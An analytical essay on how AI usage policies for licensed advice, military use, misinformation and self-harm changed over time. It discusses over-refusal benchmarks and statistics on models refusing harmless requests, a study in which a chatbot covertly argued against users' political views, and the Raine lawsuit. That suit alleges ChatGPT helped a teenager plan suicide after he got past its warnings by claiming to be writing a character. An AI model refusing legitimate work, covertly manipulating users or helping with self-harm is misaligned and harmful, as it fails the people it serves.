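Developers have described training models directly on their policies. Klyman quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which describes training the model to refuse "direct requests for illicit advice". Meta's report on Llama 2 listed "unqualified advice" on medicine, finance and law alongside terrorism and self-harm among the risks that the model's training was meant to reduce. The list corresponds to the model's licence. Anyone who downloaded Llama 2 got a model with this training, even a clinic whose doctors would have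 reviewed every answer.

Rules also pass from one company's policy to another company's model. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) condenses research taxonomies and the policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic into eight categories, including self-harm, misinformation and privacy, and gives each an objective and a set of responses. Under the privacy entry in the Hugging Face text, "the AI must refuse" if a user wants to reveal someone's personal information. The misinformation entry covers a user who "is spreading falsehoods" as well as one who requests disinformation, so it applies to people who sincerely believe what they are repeating.

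Wang and colleagues gathered about 530,000 harmful instructions from 18 existing datasets and removed near-duplicates, which left 41,000. OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned each instruction to a category. It put a request for a deceptive email to steal banking details under privacy, though a reader of OpenAI's 2021 rules would have looked under deception. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, then received each instruction with the matching policy and wrote out its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o graded the reasoning and answers on safety, logic and whether they applied only the relevant rules. Only 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the researchers selected 1,000 of them to preserve variety.

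Those 1,000 examples were enough to change five smaller models that DeepSeek had released. Averaged over four benchmarks, the share of safe responses rose from 45.4% to 93.3% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 55.7% to 94.6% for one with 8 billion. For the larger model, the training took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards. Three of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses disallowed requests. Company policies had shaped the training data, and the main tool for scoring responses as safe was Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta.

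Self-harm remained a category at every stage, but the eight categories leave out licensed advice. Wang and colleagues give no reason, but the omission fits Klyman's observation that developers put less effort into training refusals for less commonly prohibited uses. Meta trained Llama 2 on its advice rule, and two years later a team working from Meta's policies left that rule out.

### Rules that shrank

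Company rules can also shrink. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* (Bai, 2024) describes how the company reorganized its rules into three lists that day. The new version dropped the military example. It prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and still gave developing or using weapons as an example.

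OpenAI told The Intercept, which broke the story in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), that it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also said it wanted to take on some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson told Army Technology that it had been unclear whether the old word "military" would have allowed such projects. The DARPA explanation shows that the revision was more than a clarification, because OpenAI named a use it wanted the new text to permit. Palazzolo pointed out in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower restriction could also open up the lucrative defence market.

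OpenAI argued that its old ban on military use also excluded beneficial work, not that military use had become less dangerous. This is partly right, since an army that uses a chatbot for paperwork hurts nobody directly. The dispute is about uses between paperwork and weapons. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that a weapon can't be separated from the command and control infrastructure around it. On that view, the new rule permits help with warfare as long as the model isn't used directly in a weapon. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, objected that the new policy emphasized compliance with the law over safety.

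OpenAI has since replaced the ban with an approval requirement. Its policy, in force since 20 November 2026, prohibits national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses "without our review and approval" and explicitly lists conventional weapons. Approved customers must preserve human judgment over the use of force. Judging whether the category is now wider or narrower than in 2023 would require knowing which projects OpenAI approves.

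The January 2024 revision also removed a ban on depicting violence. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* suggests that the reason was a change of focus or legal strategy. A simpler explanation is that the ban covered more than OpenAI's own classifier was meant to catch. The company's 2022 moderation taxonomy already treated neutral depictions of violence in context as harmless.

The advice rule went through four versions in under four years.

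| In force from | What OpenAI prohibited | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Tailored legal or financial advice; telling people whether they have a health condition or how to treat one | Review by a qualified person, for legal and financial advice only |
| January 2024 | Tailored legal, medical or financial advice | Review by a qualified professional, with disclosure of the AI's role and limits |
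| October 2025 | "Provision of tailored advice that requires a license" | Appropriate involvement of a licensed professional |
| November 2026 | Building or offering AI tools that give others such advice | Appropriate involvement of a licensed professional |

In October 2025 OpenAI merged its three lists into one policy for all its products. The old advice clause, which techyes' *Chatgpt legal medical advice rumor* reproduces, was under a heading about impairing the safety, wellbeing or rights of others. The new clause lacked that heading, so a literal reader could conclude that people were no longer allowed to ask about their own leases or symptoms. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports that ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked, and that the lawyers who celebrated a ban on legal advice were therefore wrong.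 The law firm Baker Donelson also expected the tools to work as before and saw the revision as an attempt to limit liability.

If the rule was meant to protect people from bad advice, it made little sense for the model to keep giving that advice. Liability better explains why a company would prohibit the advice and still provide it, since the company can then argue in court that the user broke the rules.

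The 2026 wording removes most of this mismatch. People may ask for advice for themselves, while a firm that sells a legal chatbot to others needs a lawyer involved. OpenAI also expanded the policy slightly by banning any implication that the AI itself holds professional credentials. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists changes on training rival models, young people, high-stakes and national security uses, and companies that resell access. It doesn't mention the narrower advice rule, so the reason for that change can only be inferred. OpenAI probably wanted its policy to match what ChatGPT already did, but it would have written much the same text if it wanted to leave responsibility with the firms that build on its models.

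When a company narrows a rule, the taxonomies and benchmarks that researchers derived from it do not change. AIR 2024 is still based on OpenAI's January 2024 clause. A model that answers a tenant's question about her own lease, as OpenAI's policy now allows, could still lose points on a benchmark from 2024.

### Measuring over-refusal

Researchers call it *over-refusal* when a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a forbidden one. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) summarizes the two classic tests. XSTest, a set of 250 safe, handwritten prompts, showed that models often react to single words, such as "kill" when a programmer asks how to kill a process. OR-Bench has 80,000 benign prompts that seem toxic, divided into ten categories.

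A second language model usually scores a test by sorting each reply into one of three classes: an answer, a direct refusal, or an indirect refusal that offers alternatives without answering. The over-refusal rate is the share of replies in either refusal class. The sorting seems fairly reliable. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compared two judge models from different companies on 270 replies, and they agreed on 95.2% of the replies both classified. Some judgments failed because the second judge's safety training interfered.

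Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, ran a fixed set of models on four existing tests and on their own.

| Test | Prompts | Sensitive topics | Average share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 18 | 12.1% |
| OKTest | 350 | 18 | 19.8% |
| PHTest | 3,260 | 10 | 14.0% |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 | 10 | 6.2% |
| FalseReject | 16,000 | 44 | 40.5% |

The differences come largely from how researchers chose the prompts. For FalseReject, one model wrote requests that looked dangerous, another criticized them, and the researchers kept only those that at least one model in a test pool refused. Human annotators then selected the final test questions. A refusal rate of 40.5% on such prompts is a poor measure of how often ordinary users meet a refusal, but it is more useful for comparing models. DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5% of the test questions, while GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet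 complied with fewer than half.

Those models are now old, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six recent models score almost perfectly on the classic tests. Some of this is probably real progress, and some may come from developers training on similar prompts. Zhang and colleagues published 15,000 examples for such training and found that they reduced needless refusals without making models less safe overall. Training data can therefore also shrink a category in practice while the written policy stays the same.

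Models still over-refuse in narrower settings. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* tested small models that an organization can run on its own computers, and found that they refused more when the prompt placed them in criminal legal work. Invoking legal authority also increased refusals, although one would expect it to reduce them. These refusals are a problem for court clerks whatever the cause, but they don't show that advice clauses were responsible, since the violence and drugs common in criminal cases could also have triggered them.

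A single average can hide a category that has grown too wide. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for instance, reports one combined number for XSTest and a 962-prompt portion of OR-Bench. Suppose a model refuses 40% of harmless questions about self-harm and none in nine other categories of equal size. Its average refusal rate is only 4%. Detecting the problem requires the rate for that category, before and after the change.

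Even a rate for each category would not show whether the category is justified, because someone has to decide which prompts are harmless before counting a refusal as a mistake. The annotators for FalseReject selected questions that a model could answer safely given enough context. AIR-Bench took its categories from what companies and governments had restricted. The tenant's question about her lease could reasonably appear in both, and the same refusal would then lower a model's score on FalseReject and raise it on AIR-Bench. Which score is right depends on whether unreviewed legal advice leaves tenants worse off than no advice. To find out, researchers would have to follow tenants who got an answer and tenants who got a refusal, and compare how many kept their homes.

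## Misinformation: wider bans on false content, then a partial return to deception

In September 2023, Anthropic's policy prohibited "coordinated inauthentic behavior or disinformation campaigns", fake reviews, and passing off a model's text as a human's, but it had no rule against false statements as such. The prohibited practices deceive people about who is speaking or how many people agree. The rules fit OpenAI's fear in 2019 that models like GPT-2 would make propaganda cheaper to produce.

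By June 2024 Anthropic also prohibited false or misleading information on "medical, health or science issues", even if the user believed it was true. OpenAI widened its rules too but has since returned to prohibiting deception, while Anthropic has only partly done so.

### Anthropic's rules, version by version

Two archived copies of Anthropic's policy have the same effective date, 6 June 2024, but only one lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions for government customers. Their misinformation clauses are identical.

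| In force from | False or deceptive content | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Disinformation campaigns and coordinated fake accounts | Businesses may not run targeted election campaigns or lobby |
| June 2024 | Creating and spreading misleading information; giving false or misleading information on health or science | Nobody may promote a candidate, party, issue or position, or lobby |
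| September 2025 | Creating or spreading misleading information | No deception, disruption or voter targeting |
| November 2026 | As before, with "events" added and the health and science clause kept; a new section on deceptive campaigns | No deception, disruption or voter suppression; no blanket ban on personalized targeting |

The June 2024 revision greatly expanded the political rules. The 2023 ban on campaigning had applied to businesses, but the new one applied to everybody and covered advocacy for any political "issue or position". A student who asked Claude to draft her side of a school debate on nuclear power would have broken it. Anthropic said in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) that its goal was to clarify which uses it allowed, but a fair reader of the 2023 text would have thought the student's request was allowed.

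Several of the 2024 clauses on misinformation applied only to users who "create and disseminate" misleading information, so they allowed a draft that nobody else saw. The health and science clause had no such limit and applied to anyone who "provided" false information.

Anthropic loosened its political rules in September 2025 on the grounds that its blanket ban had limited policy research, civic education and political writing. It said the ban had been appropriate while the risks to democratic processes were unknown. It still called those risks prominent and cited no evidence that they had shrunk. The same revision changed "create and disseminate" to "create or disseminate" in the misinformation rule, which extended the rule to private drafts. Anthropic's announcement didn't mention that change.

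In the policy that took effect on 12 November 2026, Anthropic replaced "Misinformation" with "Disinformation" in the category's heading. The new term is narrower, since disinformation normally means falsehood spread to deceive, but several clauses under the heading, including the one on health and science, still don't require intent. The clauses also cover slightly more than before, with the addition of misleading information about "events" and the amplification of conspiratorial narratives.

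The new section on deceptive campaigns is a bigger step back towards the 2023 approach. It prohibits fake personas, hidden sponsorship, and networks of supposedly independent websites with a common source, in commerce as well as politics. Anthropic explained in *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that it had found state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude for such campaigns, and that its existing rules against them were scattered over four sections. Most of the new section therefore reorganizes those rules. One clause that looks new bars users from planting material under a false identity so that search engines or AI systems will repeat it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, treats this clause as the main news and points out that political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalized vote targeting.

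Anthropic's election rules still depend on whether content is true. They prohibit false or misleading information in political contexts, including information about parties and policies. Anyone can check whether a leaflet gives the wrong polling day, but economists disagree about the forecasts needed to judge whether it is misleading to write that a tax cut will pay for itself.

### OpenAI's current wording

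OpenAI's February 2023 policy listed disinformation as a form of fraudulent or deceptive activity. From January 2024 its rules also named misinformation, though as an example of intentionally deceiving others. OpenAI removed both words in October 2025, when it merged its lists. It now prohibits "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", as well as election interference and "demobilization activities", meaning efforts to keep people from voting. The policy has no clause covering false statements that the speaker believes.

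OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic on politics and still bans political campaigning and lobbying. According to a help page, a campaign can use OpenAI's models to brainstorm slogans or draft a speech that a person will deliver. No one can use them to create campaign messages at scale or automate outreach to voters, even if every message is accurate and carries the candidate's name. A campaign that wants a thousand truthful versions of a leaflet therefore has more freedom with Claude than with ChatGPT. OpenAI is still the more lenient company for a writer with mistaken ideas about vitamin D.

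### False claims and false speakers

Rules on *content* prohibit statements because they are false or misleading, while rules on *conduct* prohibit deceiving people about something else, usually who is speaking, who is paying, or whether apparent supporters are real people. Both apply when someone publishes an invented news story under a fake byline, but either can apply without the other.

In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of accounts, very likely in Russia, that promoted a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. The operators had copied 34 of 36 sampled articles on the institute's website from elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). One was a real paper on migration governance, which the site attributed to an Australian professor of food science. A fact-checker could have confirmed every sentence in the paper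 and still missed the deception. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar, earlier case in which a network invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer whose criticism of the United States may well have been sincere.

A company that enforces a content rule has to decide what is true. It can look up the answer to a simple question, such as the date of an election. For a disputed question, it must choose an authority, and that choice may settle the dispute for everyone who uses the product. To enforce a conduct rule, the company must instead establish facts about the user, such as whether 70 websites have one owner. People who disagree politically can usually agree on what would count as evidence of that.

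Conduct rules also have drawbacks. Some people have good reasons to use a false name. Hamilton, Madison and Jay published the *Federalist Papers* as "Publius", and a dissident may need a pseudonym to stay out of prison. Anthropic's new section prohibits fake personas only when they serve to mislead people about matters such as origin or how widely others hold a view, but someone still has to decide whether a pseudonym does that. Disclosure may also do less than its supporters hope. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert. A label that named a foreign government might have had a different effect.

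### The laboratory-leak hypothesis

Facebook's ban on one claim about COVID-19 shows how a content rule can go wrong. In February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and other health bodies, the company expanded its list of false claims it would remove to include the claim that the virus was "man-made or manufactured". On 26 May it took that claim off the list, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin.

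Nobody had proved the claim in the meantime, but 18 scientists had written in *Science* that an accidental laboratory release and a natural spillover from animals both remained viable explanations. On the day of Facebook's reversal, President Biden announced that he had given US intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the question. The question is still open. In January 2025 the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely, with low confidence. That June a WHO advisory group found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin but couldn't rule out a laboratory leak.

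Facebook's mistake was to treat an open question as closed, and it would still have been a mistake if the virus turned out to have come from a market. The rule's wording made things worse because moderators and users could easily confuse the claim that the virus escaped from a laboratory with the claim that it was manufactured. A natural virus can also escape, as when a researcher catches it from a sample, and the rule, read literally, didn't cover that version of the hypothesis.

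We can't tell from one reversal how often such rules are wrong. The same list included the claim that vaccines cause autism, which large studies have repeatedly failed to support. Yet a company that simply defers to official bodies would have trouble even with this claim. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, under new leadership, changed its website to state that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, even though the findings of the large studies hadn't changed.

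A mistaken ban on a claim can be harder to reverse in a language model than on Facebook, which could drop a claim from its list in a day. If a developer had trained a model early in 2021 to treat the laboratory hypothesis as false, the model might have kept refusing to help with it until someone noticed and corrected the problem. A journalist who asked for the best arguments for the hypothesis in March 2021 would have got a refusal or a lecture. A rule on conduct would have allowed her request but still stopped a government from using invented local reporters to spread the hypothesis, whether or not it is true.

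### Pressure from Washington

Whoever decides what is true for millions of users will attract political pressure. Mark Zuckerberg, head of Facebook's parent company Meta, wrote to a congressional committee in August 2024 that the Biden administration had pressed the company for months to take down some COVID-19 content. Under President Trump, the pressure was to remove less.

In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, had given new instructions to the outside researchers working with its AI Safety Institute. The instructions removed work on tracing where content comes from and labelling synthetic material, and added work on reducing "ideological bias". In July the administration's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework,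 a voluntary guide for companies.

Concern about censorship gives some support to the July recommendation, because the term "misinformation" encourages officials to judge what is true. It gives much less support to the March change, which ended government support for tools that show where a video came from. Those tools are the approach least open to the objection, because no one has to rule on whether the video's message is correct.

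An executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", told agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December on writing these principles into contracts. The order covers only government purchases and doesn't restrict what companies may offer the public. But it also needs someone, possibly a federal buyer, to decide whether a model's answers prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, as the first principle requires.

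It is hard to tell how much this influenced the companies. Anthropic announced its looser political rules three weeks after the order, and it listed "regulatory developments" among the reasons for the revision as a whole. For the political rules it cited complaints from users, a plausible reason given how much the old ban covered. It also kept its health and science clause in two further revisions, which a company anxious to please the administration would probably not have done. OpenAI dropped the word "misinformation" three months after the order and said only that it wanted one set of policies for all its products.

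### How well AI persuades people

OpenAI had already narrowed its view of the danger in its Preparedness Framework, which lists the capabilities it tests for because they could cause severe harm. The first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, planning to rely on its model specification, its investigations of influence operations, and its ban on political campaigning, which is still in force. The revised framework tracked only risks that met several conditions, including that the harm be measurable and severe. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and changed opinions rarely fit that description. But the removal also meant that a high enough persuasion score could no longer hold back a release.

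The laboratory evidence has become stronger since then. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discuss it by text for about 14 minutes, and rate it again. Some talked to an AI system and others to elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic, and the AI systems moved it by a further 4.6 points. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

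Much of the advantage came from volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had by then trained against it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments.

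These results don't justify a ban on false content, because a system that persuades by supplying a lot of information can use true information. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If that distinction is right, persuasiveness is a safety problem mainly when someone combines it with deceit.

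However, false claims can persuade just as well. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and participants trusted AI more after hearing the case for the conspiracy. A later correction reversed the effect. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. This is the best experimental support for policies that consider content, and it suggests that they should address the model's own answers as well as what users may ask for.

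All of these experiments put people into a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. They built a working chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters used for four weeks before the experiment and eight weeks during it. For some, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary version, and part of that group had one openly persuasive chat at the end.

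Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open chat. In a vote on the policy, these shifts would have been worth about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The stealth chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities were no more persuaded. The stealth group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

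The tenfold gap probably overstates the difference in lasting influence. Velez and colleagues measured the open chat's effect immediately after it ended, but many of the stealth arguments were weeks old when their effect was measured. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, the stealth effect was nearly three times as large as in the full sample, although the researchers caution against treating this difference as causal. They also tested only one issue, using a deliberately restrained instruction and paid participants, and a determined company could go further.

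The experiment bears only indirectly on usage policies because it modelled a company that secretly steers its own users, while usage policies restrict customers. A campaign that texts voters and has a model answer their replies is closer to the setting Hackenburg and colleagues studied. OpenAI's ban on automated outreach covers that campaign, and Anthropic's rules cover it if the campaign conceals that a machine is writing.

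### How far the campaigns reached

Since about 2024 the companies have published reports on the influence operations they find, which allow a more direct test of the fears of 2019. Several reports rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists four of them, followed by the fake think tank that OpenAI found.

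| Operation | Output | Category |
|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency selling influence to clients | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, on some 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Turkish firm's election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news outlet | Two |
| One operator supporting an opposition party in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories | Three |
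| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Scripts and articles for a radio station that broadcast daily | Four |
| International Burke Institute | Social media posts promoting a website of mostly copied articles | Low end of Three |

OpenAI was right in 2019 that models would make such work cheaper. The Bangladeshi operator produced stories in batches with a custom program, and one staff member at a Russian outlet could do work that had needed several. There is much weaker support for OpenAI's other expectation, that the output would mislead the public on a large scale. Most of the content that Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement. The widest reach came through state radio and television, which already had audiences before using a language model. One post that Anthropic matched to a Russian state outlet's Telegram channel had about 2,000 views.

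These are only the operations that the companies caught, including some they stopped before an audience could form. A successful campaign that nobody detected would not appear in any report. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence about typical misuse. It can see a campaign being built but not what happens after the text leaves its platform. OpenAI, in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), adds that operators may use several models at different stages, so each company may see only part of a campaign. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that technology this persuasive, available to every campaign and intelligence agency, ought to have left visible effects by now. That inference is reasonable for large effects, but small ones could go unnoticed and still decide a close election.

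The reports support rules on conduct much better than rules on truth. The French agency took real news stories and rewrote them with opposite slants for different audiences. A rule on truth would have required someone to judge thousands of slants in 20 languages, whereas the fake journalists and shared ownership exposed the network. A rule that considers intent would cover even the Bangladeshi operation, whose stories were plainly invented, because its operator had written that "no one knows the news is fake".

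### The case for a broad rule on health

Rules against deceit don't cover false medical advice given sincerely. Suppose a father believes that drinking chlorine dioxide, a bleach, cured his son's autism. He asks a model to write a leaflet for other parents and signs it with his own name. He isn't lying, and he wants to help, but a child whose parents follow his advice could be badly hurt.

This case for a content rule is strong. The harm is physical, the victim is a child who had no say, and the evidence that bleach is dangerous will not be overturned in three months. Readers may also be unable to judge the leaflet, particularly when a model has given it the tone and structure of real medical advice. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has a clause that clearly covers the father, though OpenAI's models may refuse him anyway.

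A company could also apply the rule mainly to its model, so that Claude declines to write that bleach cures autism and explains why. If the company makes a mistake under this approach, the user goes without a paragraph of text, whereas he could lose his account if the company treated his request as a violation. Findings by Costello and colleagues suggest that the milder approach can work, at least for conspiracy theories, but their experiment measured beliefs and not what people did about their health, so it doesn't show that the approach would prevent injuries.

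Anthropic's clause is too broad. "Medical, health, or science issues" covers the leaflet, but it also covers the origin of a virus, the merits of a low-salt diet and much of the argument about nuclear power. A clause limited to claims that would lead someone to take something dangerous or give up an effective treatment would still block the father's leaflet, while allowing the arguments the journalist wanted in March 2021. Someone would still have to decide which claims are false, but they could usually rely on toxicology and clinical trials.

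## Self-harm: from promoting suicide to body image and signs of distress

Companies can justify restricting self-harm content more easily than restricting false claims, because they don't need scientists to establish that suicide is a harm. Since 2022 they have extended these rules to dieting and body image, trained models to respond to hints of danger as well as requests, and begun alerting parents. Evidence for one of these changes rarely supports the others. The most serious accusations so far, which follow a teenager's death in 2025, are that a company did too little about suicide, the original concern.

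### Eating disorders and body image

| Rule | What it covers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2021 | Content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", with eating disorders among the examples |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Facilitating or concealing "any form of self-harm, including disordered eating and unhealthy or compulsive exercise"; promoting "unhealthy or unattainable body image or beauty standards" |
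| OpenAI, October 2025 | "suicide, self-harm, or disordered eating promotion or facilitation" |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Promoting, facilitating or glamorizing suicide or self-harm; in a separate clause, promoting or facilitating eating disorders; in another, promoting "harmful idealization of body weight, shape, or type" |

OpenAI's later wording no longer mentions depiction, so a memoir of recovery from anorexia is clearly allowed. But it replaces "eating disorders" with "disordered eating", a wider term which includes habits that fall short of a diagnosis, such as regularly skipping meals.

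Anthropic went much further in 2024, covering "unhealthy" and compulsive exercise as well as beauty standards. Including compulsive exercise had a medical basis, because it can be a symptom of an eating disorder. "Unhealthy" exercise is broader and would also describe a runner who trains for a marathon on a bad knee. The clause on beauty standards gave the example of using the model "to critique anyone's body shape or size". Because "anyone" includes the user, a bodybuilder who described his own physique and asked which muscles needed work before a contest would have broken the rule.

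Beauty standards also lead to harm much less directly than encouragement of suicide does. Someone encouraged to end her life may act on it that night, whereas someone who sees an idealized body has to compare herself with it, become unhappy and start dieting before she is at risk of illness, and most people don't go that far. The word "unattainable" doesn't help identify the dangerous cases. An Olympic sprinter's body is unattainable for nearly everyone, and whether it is bad to admire is a contested value judgment.

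Anthropic addressed much of this in November 2026. Eating disorders now have their own clause, which mentions exercise only as a way of compensating for food. The words "unattainable" and "beauty standards" are gone, so advice on hiding wrinkles is clearly outside the rule. Critiquing bodies is still listed, but as an example of promoting a harmful ideal, and a fair reader would probably now allow an answer to the bodybuilder's question. The new text is broader in one respect, because it adds "ranking" people's bodies by size or shape, which is roughly what the judges at his contest do.

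OpenAI's rules on body shaming and unhealthy dieting apply only to minors, and it has no general rule on body image for adults. Limiting the rules to minors fits the usual justification better, since people nearly always have a teenage victim in mind.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, and on 26 August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The seven claims in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

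The Raines allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by November. At first it encouraged him to think positively. They allege that from January it gave him information about suicide methods, and that it later discouraged him from telling his mother about his thoughts and helped him draft a note. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and step in, it urged him to keep the sign hidden. The Raines also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages for self-harm and that the company did nothing.

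They also accuse OpenAI of removing a safeguard that ended such conversations automatically. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the suit's allegation that OpenAI blocked users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI answered in November 2025, calling the death devastating but denying responsibility. It argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had got around the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as "building a character". It also said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had found information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform. Finally, it argued that he had broken its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide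 or self-harm.

The court has not decided whose account is right, but both imply that the software detected the danger. A model that recommends crisis resources 100 times has detected that something is wrong, and if the Raines are right about the flags, the classifier did too. The failure they describe came afterwards, when the model kept helping and no person looked at the conversation. A longer list of forbidden subjects would have made no difference to Adam, and a more sensitive trigger probably wouldn't have either.

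OpenAI's argument from its terms of use may have some legal force. But a company forbids the promotion of suicide to protect people like Adam, and if it can cite the same rule against a boy who was in danger, the rule also protects the company from liability for harm to him.

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement that supports part of their case. The company acknowledged that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide and then, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. Although these admissions don't prove what happened to Adam, they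 make it harder to regard 100 referrals as evidence that the system worked, because a system can make all of those referrals and still fail in the way OpenAI described.

In February 2026 a judge combined the case with 11 others, against the Raines' wishes, and halted them all until a trial judge took over, as the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) records. By December, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which that stricter standard doesn't apply.

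One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI's statement. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death in conversations about Stoic philosophy. He also alleges that it agreed to help Mathias schedule social media posts for after his death. If this is accurate, the model missed an explicit warning sign after OpenAI had already reported large improvements.

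State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight attorneys general filed separate suits with large identical passages on 14 October. As Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents, while its products assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it. The suits also cover bad medical and tax advice, harm to critical thinking, and agents that commit computer crimes. This range of claims shows that plaintiffs can stretch "safety" as well as companies can, but the seriousness of the suicide allegations doesn't depend on the other claims.

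### From requests to hints

OpenAI's 2021 rule described texts, but since early 2023, according to the August statement, the company has also trained its models to respond to what users reveal about themselves. When someone writes that they want to hurt themselves, the models are trained to respond with sympathy and suggest where to find help. In October 2025, OpenAI revised its model specification to have the model "pay closer attention to indirect signals" of suicide risk. By the following April, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described looking for warning signs across one long conversation or several, because a message can seem harmless on its own.

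This expands the 2021 rule, which a fair reader wouldn't have applied to a man who mentions saying goodbye to his friends and then asks for help with his will. But the harm is still death or injury to the user. The only change is that the model now responds to weaker evidence. That makes this expansion easier to defend than the one to beauty standards, provided that the response suits weak evidence.

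OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators.

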